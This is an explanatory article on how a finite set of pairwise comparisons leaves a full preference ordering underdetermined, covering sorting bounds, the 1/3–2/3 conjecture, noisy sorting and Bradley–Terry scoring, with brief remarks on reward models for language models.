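# Underdetermination of a full preference ordering by finite pairwise comparisons

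## What a set of comparisons fixes and what it leaves open

A preference ordering is a ranking, from best to worst, of everything a person might choose among. Nobody can observe such a ranking directly, so economists, psychologists and computer scientists usually infer it by asking a person to choose between two things at a time. A finite set of answers usually fits many rankings, a problem called underdetermination. For example, a diner who has compared every pair among five soups and every pair among five desserts has given twenty answers, but 252 complete rankings of the ten dishes agree with all of them. Underdetermination affects sorting programs, consumer surveys and the training of language models, whose developers collect people's choices between pairs of texts.

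### Options, comparisons and orderings

An option is anything a person can compare with something else, such as an item on a list, a lottery ticket, a text, or a sequence of actions. A comparison is a person's answer when asked which of two options they prefer. An ordering ranks all the options. It is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair, and transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

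Both properties are assumptions about people, and philosophers dispute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them but may clearly prefer the first cup to the last, so indifference is not transitive. Completeness fails for someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Finite comparisons can leave an ordering underdetermined even when a person's preferences are complete and transitive, because the gaps are in the observer's record of the answers. This section therefore sets ties aside until they affect the argument.

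If the person makes no mistakes, the answers and everything that follows from them by transitivity form a partial order, a transitive ranking without cycles that may leave some pairs unranked. A linear extension of a partial order is a complete ordering that keeps every ranking in the partial order. An ordering fits the comparisons if it reproduces all of them, so the orderings that fit are exactly the linear extensions of this partial order.

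Every finite partial order has at least one linear extension. If the partial order leaves two options X and Y unranked, we can place X above Y and add whatever follows by transitivity. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would require a chain of answers leading from Y down to X, and the pair would then already have been ranked. Repeating this step until no unranked pair remains produces a linear extension. The same argument works with Y placed above X. So whenever no chain of answers connects two options, the answers are consistent with full orderings that rank them either way.

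### Four options and two answers

Let the options be four wines, A, B, C and D, and let the person give two answers: "A over B" and "C over D". Four options have 24 possible orderings. "A over B" rules out half of them and "C over D" half of the remainder, which leaves six (best wine first):

- A, B, C, D
- A, C, B, D
- A, C, D, B
- C, A, B, D
- C, A, D, B
- C, D, A, B

The person has answered for two of the six possible pairs, and the other four remain open. A ranks above C in three of the six orderings and below it in three, and the same is true of B and D. A ranks above D in five of the orderings, and C ranks above B in five. Inferring from these counts that the person probably prefers A to D requires assuming that the six orderings are equally likely, and the two answers don't support that assumption. If C and D are red wines, A and B are white, and the person almost always drinks red,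 then C, D, A, B may be the most likely ordering.

How much a third answer helps depends on the question and the answer. If the observer asks about B and C and hears "B over C", the ordering A, B, C, D is complete after three answers. "C over B" would rule out only that ordering and leave five. Asking about A and C is safer because it leaves three orderings either way. It is also part of a procedure that always orders four options within five comparisons.

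The same pattern occurs on a much larger scale in the training of language models. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that gives each text a score, on people's choices between pairs of texts. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The model will still give either the poem or the program a higher score.

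### Utility functions and the sizes of gaps

A utility function gives each option a number, such that preferred options get higher numbers. Every ordering of a finite list has one: give each option the number of options that rank below it. Every such ordering also has infinitely many others. Let u be a utility function and let f be any increasing function, such as cubing or adding ten. If u(A) is greater than u(B), then f(u(A)) is greater than f(u(B)), and the reverse holds too. The transformed numbers therefore produce exactly the same ordering. For a finite list this is also the full extent of the freedom, since any two utility functions for the same ordering are increasing transformations of each other. (Pair off their values from lowest to highest and join the points with straight lines.)

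Suppose the person has now compared all six pairs of wines, and the ordering is A, B, C, D. A utility function that gives the wines 4, 3, 2 and 1 fits every answer, and so does one that gives them 100, 3, 2 and 1. No pairs remain to ask about, so error-free comparisons over the list cannot distinguish a small gap between A and B from an enormous one. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification problems in econometrics, describes utility in such cases as ordinally but not cardinally identified.

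The size of the gap matters when someone has to weigh risks. Suppose the person can choose between wine B for certain and a coin toss that yields A or D. If people value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, the first utility function makes the toss worth 2.5 and B worth 3, so the person takes B. The second function makes the toss worth 50.5, so the person takes the toss. Both functions rank the four wines in the same order.

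This also suggests a remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If the options include lotteries, and the person values each lottery by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, then each answer about a lottery restricts the sizes of the gaps. Preferring B to the coin toss, for example, rules out the function with the 100 in it. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. Errors can also help. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores, so the frequency of each answer provides information about the gap.

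Incomplete answers leave even more freedom. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes the whole set of utility functions compatible with a person's incomplete preferences. For a finite list of options, a finite number of linear inequalities defines this set. With the two original answers about wine, the inequalities are that u(A) is at least u(B) and that u(C) is at least u(D). Aryal proves that, for finite lists, one option ranks at least as high as another in the partial order implied by the answers exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number.

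### Too few answers, or answers of the wrong kind

Comparisons can leave something open for two reasons that people often confuse. An ordering or utility function is underdetermined if more than one fits the comparisons made so far, and non-identifiable if more than one would fit even unlimited data of the same kind. After "A over B" and "C over D", the ranking of A against C is underdetermined, and comparing them directly will settle it. The size of the utility gap between A and B is non-identifiable from error-free comparisons of the four wines, because even all six answers don't determine it.

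The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew this distinction in 1949. He proposed imagining that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can reveal, and then asking what would remain unknown. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, while only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can reduce identification problems. An observer who mistakes an identification problem for a statistical one will keep collecting answers that cannot help.

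Whether a missing ranking is underdetermined or non-identifiable depends on what counts as the same kind of data. If the developers may ask people to compare a poem with a program, the missing ranking between them is merely underdetermined, since more comparisons could settle it. If the collection procedure only pairs texts of the same type, the ranking across types is non-identifiable, however many comparisons the developers collect.

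Pairwise comparisons can also leave open how the utilities of different options vary together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) considers options whose utilities vary at random, with a joint normal distribution. A choice between two options depends only on the difference between their utilities. If one option wins 84 percent of the time, its average lead may be 1 with a standard deviation of 1, or 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second case would arise if the two utilities rose and fell almost together. The paper proves that no number of pairwise comparisons can recover the correlations. It then turns to a new kind of data, Manski's second remedy, in which people pick the best of three options.

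In other models, comparisons cannot determine even the ordering. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who may overlook the difference between two options and fall back on a default. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in reward, multiplied by the person's attention to it, plus a default leaning. Suppose people choose X over Y 75 percent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.1. With attention set to 1, X may be better by 2 units with a default leaning of 0.9 against it, or worse by 2 units with a default leaning of 3.1 towards it. The paper proves that for any rewards and any comparison probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, some set of defaults makes the two consistent. It concludes that a larger model, more samples of the same sort or a prior (a probability assigned in advance to each possible set of rewards)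 cannot by itself recover the rewards that people would endorse on reflection. The result depends on how freely the defaults can vary, and a researcher with independent evidence about them could rule out most of these explanations.

Non-identifiability is sometimes harmless. A host who only wants to know which wine to serve loses nothing by setting the utility of the worst wine to 0 and that of the best to 1. Lewbel calls such a restriction a free normalization if it doesn't change the quantities that matter. Fixing the gap between A and B by convention would not be a free normalization for the person facing the coin toss, because the choice depends on that gap. Work on learning behaviour from comparisons often accepts this limit explicitly. *UBP2* (2026), which concerns programs that learn from people's choices between stretches of behaviour, does not claim to recover the true reward and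 aims for a proxy that yields the same preferences.

### What a learner adds to the answers

Before seeing any data, an observer has to choose an admissible class, which is the set of orderings or utility functions to consider possible. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, show why this choice is unavoidable once ties are allowed. In their setting, a person must pick one of two options, and the pick shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the other. A person who is indifferent between all options could make any series of picks, so no experiment can exclude total indifference unless the observer restricts the class.

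When the admissible class is narrow, a few answers can determine a full ordering. Suppose that wine A costs 10 euros, C 20, B 30 and D 40, and that the observer considers only two orderings possible, cheapest first and dearest first. The single answer "A over B" then selects A, C, B, D. Nobody compared A with C, so their ranking depends on the assumption about prices. If the person cares about grape variety instead, that ranking may be wrong, and the answers may never reveal the mistake. A later answer of "D over C" would reveal it, because neither ordering fits both answers.

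If several members of the class still fit, a learner (any procedure, human or automatic, that turns comparisons into an ordering) needs another basis for choosing one. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one fitting candidate over another. This definition follows the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and Gordon and desJardins quote him and broaden his notion. They call a bias representational if it limits which candidates a learner can consider, as an admissible class does, and procedural if it governs the search among those candidates.

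Every learner that returns a single ordering from insufficient data must have such a bias. The two answers about wine are consistent with all six orderings listed above, so something else must determine which one the learner returns, such as alphabetical order, the starting values of a neural network, or a preference for simple formulas. Drawing an ordering at random doesn't remove the bias, because the learner's designer has set the odds. A learner can avoid the bias by returning all six orderings or the partial order itself, but a host with one bottle to open must still pick A or C, and that choice requires a bias.

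Any attempt to recover an ordering from comparisons raises four questions: how many comparisons it takes, what a given finite number of them leaves undetermined, what even infinitely many would leave undetermined, and which assumption would settle the rest.

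## Sorting a list when every answer is correct

Suppose a person ranks all the options, never makes a mistake and never changes their mind. Recovering their ordering is the same task as sorting a list when the only allowed operation is to compare two entries and see which comes first. Results about sorting therefore show how many questions an observer needs to ask, and which ones.

### The minimum number of questions

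There are n! orderings of n options, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. A question about options X and Y divides the orderings that fit the answers so far into those with X above Y and those with Y above X. One group contains at least half of these orderings, and in the worst case the answer leaves that group, so at least n!/2^k orderings still fit after k answers. The observer can stop only when a single ordering is left, so k must be at least log₂(n!), rounded up to a whole number.

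Five options have 120 orderings. Six answers can distinguish at most 64 orderings and seven can distinguish 128, so the lower bound is seven questions. Seven are also enough. The observer first compares A with B and C with D, and then compares the two winners. Suppose the answers are "A over B", "C over D" and "A over C". This puts A, C and D in order, with B somewhere below A. The observer then places E among A, C and D with two more questions, comparing it first with C and then with A or D. At most three options are now below A in the ordering (C, D and perhaps E), so two questions are enough to place B among them if the observer starts in the middle.

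This is a small instance of a method that Ford and Johnson published in 1959. Stober and Weiß (2022) explain in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* that the method reaches the bound for every list of up to 11 options. For 12 options the bound is 29 questions. Their answers could in principle distinguish 536,870,912 orderings, only 12 percent more than the 479,001,600 that exist, so a procedure with 29 questions would have to split the remaining orderings almost evenly every time. Mark Wells showed by an exhaustive computer search in 1964 that no procedure can do this, so 12 options need 30 questions. Stober and Weiß extended this kind of search and found that 16, 17 and 18 options need 46, 50 and 54 questions, in each case one more than the bound. Donald Knuth had conjectured that 45 would be enough for 16 options.

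For 100 options the bound is 525 questions, and a simple procedure comes close to it. The observer inserts the options one at a time into a sorted list, comparing each new option first with the middle one, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Placing the last option among the other 99 takes at most seven questions, and sorting the whole list takes at most 573. Since 100 options form 4,950 pairs, the observer asks about fewer than one pair in eight.

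The procedure infers the order of the other 4,377 or more pairs by assuming transitivity, and it never tests whether the person's preferences are transitive. It only asks about pairs whose order the earlier answers leave open, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would still end up with a sorted list, and the answers would not reveal the cycle. If the person's preferences are complete and transitive, enough answers determine the whole ordering, and only the sizes of the utility gaps remain undetermined.

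### Why neighbours need a direct comparison

Two options are neighbours if one ranks immediately above the other in the person's ordering. To be certain of the ordering, an observer has to ask about every pair of neighbours directly. If neighbours X and Y swap places, no other pair changes its order, because every other option ranks either above both or below both. The original and swapped orderings therefore both fit the person's answers until the observer asks about X and Y.

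A list of 100 options has 99 pairs of neighbours, and the answers about them are also sufficient, because everything else follows by transitivity. Someone who already knew the ordering could prove it correct with 99 answers. Sorting takes several hundred because the observer doesn't know at first which options are neighbours. The insertion procedure is adaptive, meaning that each question depends on earlier answers, and most of its questions are needed to find out which options are neighbours.

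An observer who must write the whole questionnaire in advance cannot do this. Any two options are neighbours in some orderings, so a questionnaire that leaves out a pair fails for everyone who ranks those two options next to each other. A fixed questionnaire that guarantees recovery must therefore contain every pair, which for 100 options means 4,950 questions instead of 573. A random selection of 573 pairs includes, on average, only 11 or 12 of the 99 pairs of neighbours.

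Even a questionnaire that asks about a random 90 percent of the pairs, which is 4,455 questions, omits about 10 of the 99 pairs of neighbours on average. The chance that it includes all 99 is less than one in 30,000. If it omits 10 and no two of them share an option, the observer can swap the options within any combination of those pairs without contradicting an answer, so at least 1,024 orderings fit.

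The most extreme case is a questionnaire that contains every pair except neighbours in the true order. With 100 options, that is 98 percent of the possible questions. If the options are numbered from 1 to 100 in that order, option 1 ranks above options 3 to 100, so only option 2 could come before it. Either option 1 comes first, which leaves 99 options in the same situation, or option 2 comes first and option 1 second, which leaves 98. The number of fitting orderings for 100 options is therefore the number for 99 plus the number for 98. This rule produces the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), which reaches about 5.7 × 10^20 for 100 options.

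All of these orderings put each option within one place of its true rank, which may be accurate enough for some purposes. But neighbours in rank can be far apart in utility. In the wine example, the best wine had a utility of 100 and the next a utility of 3, so confusing them would be a serious mistake for the host.

### Starting from answers already given

An observer often has some answers before starting to sort. Michael Fredman studied this problem in 1976, and computer scientists now call it sorting under partial information. Let P be the partial order that the existing answers imply, and let e(P) be the number of its linear extensions, which are the full orderings consistent with those answers. The same halving argument applies with e(P) in place of n!, so the observer needs at least log₂ e(P) further questions in the worst case.

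After "A over B" and "C over D", six orderings of the four wines fit. Since log₂ 6 is about 2.6, at least three more questions are needed in the worst case. Asking about A and C splits the six orderings 3 to 3, and two more questions can separate the remaining three. Asking about A and D splits them 5 to 1. The answer "D over A" would settle the ordering, because only C, D, A, B has D above A. But "A over D" leaves five orderings, which can take three more questions to separate, for a total of four.

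The observer counts the six orderings to set a limit on the number of questions in the worst case. This limit holds whatever the person prefers, so the orderings don't have to be equally likely.

The bound of log₂ e(P) can also be lower than the number of questions needed. For the questionnaire that left out only the pairs of neighbours, the bound is 69, but if options 1 to 100 really are in that order, the observer still has to ask about all 99 of those pairs.

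### How evenly a question can split the orderings

An even split isn't always possible. If the only answer so far is "A over B" and nobody has compared C with anything, the orderings that fit are A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Asking about A and C splits them 2 to 1, and so does asking about B and C. According to the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, this is the worst case, so whenever more than one ordering fits, some option X ranks above some option Y in at least a third and at most two thirds of those orderings.

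Sergey Kislitsyn proposed the conjecture in 1968, and Fredman and Nathan Linial later proposed it independently. As *Fast and Simple Sorting Using Partial Information* (Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues, 2024) explains, a list can be sorted by repeatedly finding a well-balanced pair and asking about it. If the conjecture is true, each answer can eliminate at least a third of the remaining orderings, so about 1.71 × log₂ e(P) questions always suffice.

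In 1984 Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved a weaker version with 3/11, about 0.273, in place of 1/3, which guarantees a complete ordering within about 2.18 × log₂ e(P) questions. They calculated each option's average position across all linear extensions and chose two options that the answers leave unranked and whose averages differ by at most one. They then used geometric inequalities to show that each order of the two appears in at least 3/11 of the extensions. In 1995 Graham Brightwell, Stefan Felsner and William Trotter raised the figure to (5 − √5)/10, about 0.2764, by examining groups of three options.

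The 1995 figure stood for more than 30 years. Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3-2/3 Conjecture*, trace the obstacle to a list in which no neighbours have been compared with each other. Near the middle of a long list like this, two neighbours trade places in about 27.64 percent of the linear extensions. At either end the figure is about 38.2 percent, so in a finite list there is always a better pair to compare. A list that is infinite in both directions has no ends, and its best split is exactly the 1995 figure. A proof that also works for infinite lists therefore cannot improve on that figure, and mathematicians had no tools that distinguished finite lists from infinite ones.

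Aires and colleagues overcame this obstacle by treating three kinds of partial order separately. Their argument uses two measures, width and range. The width of a partial order is the size of the largest set of options in which no two are ranked against each other. Its range is the largest number of options that any single option has yet to be ranked against.

- If the range is small, they choose a group of three options that includes one whose average position is unusually far from its place in the list, which picks up the effect of the ends. The improvement is minute. For a range of seven, the smallest for which the conjecture itself was open, the guaranteed gain is about 2 × 10^−23.
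- If the width is large, they prove that some question splits the orderings at least as evenly as about 0.368 to 0.632, which is better than the conjecture requires.
- If the width is small and the range is large, they rely on Aires and Kahn (2025), in *Variance vs. range for linear extensions*, who had proved that some question comes close to an even split.

The general bound is now 0.2764 plus a tiny constant that they did not calculate. The proof also shows that in any counterexample, each option must be unranked against only a limited number of others, although that limit may be enormous. The conjecture was still open on 30 October 2026, when Aires and colleagues wrote that they would be astonished to see it fully resolved. In November, Kozma and Tan (2026) still listed it as a conjecture in *Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems*.

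Kahn and Saks also conjectured in 1984 that the best available split approaches one half as the width grows. Two options that appear in no answer always split evenly, because swapping their names changes nothing. The conjecture is interesting later in the questioning, when every option has appeared in some answer and there may be no symmetric pairs left. János Komlós proved it in 1990 for partial orders in which a fixed share of the options have nothing ranked above them. Aires and Kahn (2025), in *Balancing Extensions in Posets of Large Width*, proved it for partial orders whose width is a fixed share of the number of options.

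*Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture* (Aires, September 2026) proved the conjecture in full. A small change to a partial order can change which pair is balanced, and the earlier approach of comparing options with similar average positions seems to give a bound no better than 0.368. Aires instead looked for larger patterns and showed that every sufficiently wide partial order contains one of two. In one, every possible order of a group of options occurs almost equally often. In the other, a group has an almost fixed order, and one further option falls into each available place almost equally often. At its smallest size, each pattern is a pair of options that splits the linear extensions almost evenly. The theorem therefore guarantees that a nearly ideal question exists, but doesn't specify which question it is.

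For short lists, a computer can check every case. Gupta (2026), in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, examined all 1,338,193,159,771 partial orders of 14 options, treating orders that differ only in the options' names as the same. None has a best split below one third. In 128 of them the best split is one third, and each of these is a stack of single options and copies of the three-option example above. The next lowest value is 37/106, about 0.349. Together with earlier work on shorter lists, this shows that the conjecture holds for up to 14 options.

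Gupta also confirmed a stronger conjecture for lists of this length, Marcin Peczarski's Gold Partition Conjecture, which implies that about 1.44 × log₂ e(P) questions always suffice. For the list of 100 options whose neighbours nobody has compared, log₂ e(P) is 69 and sorting takes 99 questions, almost exactly 1.44 times as many, so no smaller factor would work in general.

An observer might also use these counts to rank pairs that nobody asked about, by putting X above Y whenever most of the linear extensions do. This rule can fail to produce an ordering because the majorities can form a cycle. For example, X may rank above Y in most linear extensions, Y above Z in most, and Z above X in most. Gupta found such cycles in 478,632,938 partial orders of 14 options, which is only about 4 in every 10,000. Ranking the options by their average positions avoids cycles, but both rules give every linear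 extension equal weight, which the answers alone don't justify.

### Sorting without counting

To find the most evenly split question, an observer has to count linear extensions. Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting them is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem remains as hard when no chain of answers links more than two options, as in the example of the four wines.

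The standard method counts the orderings without listing them. For each set of options that could occupy the top places, it calculates the number of possible orders from the counts for smaller sets. With "A over B" and "C over D", the top two wines could be A and B (one order), C and D (one order) or A and C (two orders). If the top three are A, B and C, there are two orders with B third and one with C third, making three. A, C and D also have three orders, so the full list has six.

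A list of n options can have up to 2^n such sets, or about 10^15 for 50 options. In 2013 Mikko Koivisto asked whether any method could do substantially better for all partial orders. Oka (2026) answered yes in *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n*, with a method developed with the help of the AI models Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT. Its running time grows roughly as 1.791^n, which is about 250 times smaller than 2^n for 50 options. The method starts from a set of options, none of which are ranked against each other. During the count, many of these become interchangeable because the next option they all have to precede is the same, so the program only needs to record how many there are.

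Memory can be an even greater obstacle than time. Kozma and Tan found a method that needs far less memory and whose running time grows as 2.829^n, compared with 4^n for the previous method of this kind.

An observer can sort efficiently without counting the possible orderings. Kahn and Jeong Han Kim found the first reasonably fast method in 1992, and Haeupler and colleagues found a much simpler one in 2024. Their basic procedure keeps a pool of all the options that could come next, given the answers so far. It finds the best option in the pool, moves it to the end of the sorted list, and adds any options that can now come next. For the four wines, the pool starts with A and C, so the observer first asks about those two, which also splits the orderings 3 to 3. If A wins, B joins the pool and the next question is about B and C.

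With one refinement, the procedure never needs more than a fixed multiple of log₂ e(P) questions, and its running time is also within a constant factor of the minimum. The constant factor matters when a person has to answer two or three times as many questions, though it rarely matters when a computer answers them. In *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information*, van der Hoog and Rutschmann (2024) independently proved that a program that looks up fewer of the old answers before it starts asking must, in the worst case, ask more new questions.

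Observers who need only the best few options can stop much earlier. Finding the single best of 100 options takes 99 questions. Each question produces one loser, and every option except the best must lose at least once, because an option that has never lost could still be the best. Haeupler and colleagues adapted their procedure to find the top k options in order, again within a constant factor of the minimum number of questions. They mention training AI systems on human feedback as a typical use, since experts' comparisons are expensive there.

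## Ranking when answers contain errors

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same choice between risky options twice decide the same way only about 75 to 85 percent of the time. An observer who allows for such errors cannot rule out an ordering just because it contradicts an answer. In a long series of answers, even the person's true ordering will contradict some.

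The observer can instead compare orderings by their likelihood, which is the probability of getting the observed answers if that ordering is the true one. Suppose each answer is independently wrong with probability p, where 0 < p < 1/2. An ordering that contradicts k of the m answers then has likelihood p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k), so the ordering with the highest likelihood is the one that contradicts the fewest answers. No ordering has a likelihood of zero, so a finite number of answers never rules one out completely, and the observer has to accept a small chance of being wrong.

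### Errors that are independent on every question

If p is the same for every question, repetition rates of 75 to 85 percent correspond to a p between about 0.08 and 0.15. The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and go with the majority. For n options, about log n repetitions of every question make a mistake anywhere in the list unlikely, but they raise the total to the order of n(log n)². Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many questions the best procedure needs. For long lists the number is n log₂ n multiplied by the factor

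1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) × log₂((1 − p)/p)), where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With this many questions, the chance of any mistake in the list tends to zero as the list grows. No procedure can achieve that with a smaller factor.

The fraction 1/I(p) accounts for the comparisons needed to find the ordering, where I(p) is the most information, in bits, that one answer can provide. An error-free answer provides up to one bit, but at p = 0.1 an answer provides at most 0.53 bits, because the observer cannot tell which answers are wrong. As in the error-free case, identifying one ordering among n! takes log₂(n!) bits, which is close to n log₂ n for long lists.

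The other fraction accounts for the questions needed to check neighbours. Only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours, and with errors one answer is not enough. Since the list has n − 1 pairs of neighbours, the chance of error for each pair has to fall to about 1/n. At p = 0.1, each answer for X multiplies the odds that X ranks above Y by 9, and each answer for Y divides them by 9. With 100 options, the observer could keep asking about a pair until one option leads by three answers, which puts the odds at 729 to 1 in its favour. This takes fewer than four questions on average.

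Gu and Xu show that the same questions cannot serve both purposes, so the total is the sum of the two numbers of questions, not just the larger one. They consider an easier task in which the true ordering consists of small groups of consecutive options, and the observer doesn't have to sort the options within a group. Finding the groups still takes about n log₂ n / I(p) questions, all comparing options from different groups. Checking neighbours inside the groups requires further questions that compare options from the same group.

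At p = 0.1, the terms for finding the ordering (1.883) and checking it (0.394) add up to about 2.28, which is the factor that multiplies n log₂ n. The factor is about 6.6 at p = 0.25 and about 43 at p = 0.4. For 100 options, n log₂ n is 664, so the formula gives an estimate of roughly 1,500 questions at p = 0.1 and 4,400 at p = 0.25, although it is exact only in the limit of long lists.

The insertion procedure for error-free sorting is no longer close to optimal. An observer who inserts options one at a time has to check each new option against the neighbours on both sides, and this double checking raises the factor at p = 0.1 to 2.67. Gu and Xu avoid this by first sorting a small random sample. They use the sample to divide the other options into short sublists, tolerating some misplacements, and check neighbours carefully only within the sublists. Repairing the misplacements at the end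 adds little to the total number of comparisons.

### Errors that repeat

All of this assumes that repeating a question gets an independent answer. A person who remembers the earlier answer, or who misremembers how a wine tasted, will make the same mistake again. Sometimes the question can't be repeated, as when each pair of football teams plays only once. In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied this situation using a model in which asking about a pair always returns the same answer, which is wrong with probability p.

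The observer then cannot reliably recover the true ordering of a long list. Suppose p, the chance that an answer is wrong, is 0.1, and someone reveals which two of 100 options hold places 1 and 2, which two hold places 3 and 4, and so on. The observer only has to order the two options in each of the 50 pairs. As in error-free sorting, only the direct answer about each pair is relevant. The chance that all 50 answers are right is 0.9^50, or about one in 200. This limit applies even if the observer has asked about every pair of options, so the order of close neighbours is non-identifiable from such data.

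The ordering can still be recovered approximately. Braverman and Mossel consider the ordering that contradicts the fewest answers and measure how far each option is from its true place. With high probability, the sum of these distances is at most proportional to n, so options are off by at most a constant number of places on average, and the largest distance is at most proportional to log n. A wrong ordering that disagrees with the true one about d pairs can contradict as few answers as the true one only if at least half of the answers about those pairs are wrong. At p = 0.1, the chance of this is at most 4 percent for d = 10 and about 1 in 10^14 for d = 100. The number of wrong orderings grows with distance from the true one, but too slowly to offset the fall in probability.

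Braverman and Mossel's method needs only about n log n of the answers, but the computation is impractical. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* that its proven running time at p = 0.1 is n raised to a power of about 270,000. They found a method that achieves the same accuracy in time proportional to n log n, as fast as error-free sorting, if p is the same for every pair and below one quarter. They also proved that no method can do better than a largest distance proportional to log n and a total proportional to n.

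### Scores and the Bradley–Terry model

A constant p is a poor description of most choices. A diner may hesitate between two similar soups and never hesitate between soup and cold porridge. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each option X a score s(X) and setting the chance that a person chooses X over Y to

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y))).

The gap between two items' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scored item is chosen over the other. Equal scores give each item a 50 percent chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73 percent chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent.

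Only gaps between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. This freedom doesn't affect the ranking, and setting one score to zero removes it. A more serious freedom depends on which options people have compared. The comparison graph has a point for each option and a line between any two options that someone has compared. It is connected if every option can be reached from every other by following lines. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia show in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that if the graph is not connected, adding any constant to all the scores in one connected piece leaves the likelihood unchanged. For example, if people have compared only A with B and C with D, the scores of A and B can move up or down together relative to those of C and D. Similarly, comparing poems only with poems and code only with code leaves the ranking across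 the two types non-identifiable.

If the graph is connected, the scores with the highest likelihood are unique up to the added constant when they exist, but they do not always exist. If A and B are the only options and A wins all 20 comparisons, a larger gap between their scores always makes the answers more probable, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that finite estimates exist only if, within each piece of the graph, a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. If the answers contain no errors or reversals, the method therefore gives no finite estimates, and the observer needs a further assumption, such as a penalty on large scores, which then determines the size of the gaps.

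In a connected graph, a few answers can determine how one item ranks against many others. Suppose people have compared a thousand poems extensively with one another, but have compared one program with only one of the poems, ten times, choosing the program seven times. The program's estimated score is then that poem's score plus ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Its rank relative to the other 999 poems follows from those ten answers and the assumption that a single score describes each text.

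### Why near-ties dominate the cost

In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) calculated how many questions an observer needs when some pairs are harder than others. They rank options by win rate, which is an option's chance of beating another chosen at random. Their method doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, but if that model holds, ranking by win rate gives the same ordering as the model's scores.

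With two options, the win rates are the two choice rates, and d is the difference between them. Collecting 2 ln(1/δ)/d² answers and going with the majority is enough to keep the chance of picking the wrong winner below δ. Halving d therefore quadruples the number of answers. For a 5 percent chance of error, the formula gives 24 answers for a pair that people decide 75 to 25, 150 for a pair at 60 to 40, and almost 15,000 for a pair at 51 to 49.

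Long lists contain many such near-ties. If 100 options follow the Bradley–Terry model and no choice rate exceeds 75 percent, all the scores lie within a range of ln 3, or about 1.1. The average gap between neighbours is then about 0.011, which corresponds to a choice rate of 50.3 percent. By the same formula, ordering a pair that close takes about 195,000 answers. With a constant error rate of 25 percent, 24 answers are enough, however similar the two options are. The totals for noisy sorting are low because they assume a constant error rate.

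An adaptive observer can ask fewer questions. In each round, the procedure of Heckel and colleagues takes every option it hasn't yet placed, compares it with a random opponent, and updates its estimated win rate and margin of error. If the aim is to find the top k options, the procedure stops asking about an option as soon as that option is clearly on one side of the boundary between places k and k + 1. Up to logarithmic factors, each option then requires 1/d² questions, where d is the difference between its win rate and that of the nearest option on the other side of the boundary. An observer with a fixed questionnaire doesn't know where the boundary lies, so it has to measure every option as precisely as the two next to the boundary.

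If neighbouring win rates differ by about 1/n, finding the top k takes on the order of n² questions with the adaptive procedure and n³ with a fixed questionnaire. For 100 options, that is ten thousand questions versus a million, before constants and logarithmic factors. Adaptive questions save less for a complete ordering, because every option has to be told apart from its immediate neighbours and there are no easy options to drop early. With evenly spaced win rates, both designs need about n³ questions. Adaptive questions still help if only a few pairs are very close.

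An observer who accepts a few mistakes can reduce the number of questions further. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) presents a procedure for choosing the top k of n options when up to h of those chosen may be wrong. It identifies k − h options that clearly belong at the top and n − k − h that clearly don't, then assigns the 2h options in between without determining their order. This reduces the number of questions by a factor roughly proportional to h. If the observer wants the best 100 of 1,000 options and tolerates 10 mistakes, and the win rates are evenly spaced, the number of questions falls from the order of a million to the order of a hundred thousand.

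If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the pairs that are hard to order have nearly equal scores, so the ranking mistakes caused by wrong answers often involve only small differences in score.

### What errors reveal about strength of preference

The frequency of errors can provide information that error-free answers lack. Someone who chooses A over B 95 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time seems to see a bigger difference between A and B than between B and C. How much bigger depends on the error curve, the function that turns a score gap into a choice rate. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal distribution, which follows if the person's impression of each option varies around its score with normally distributed noise.

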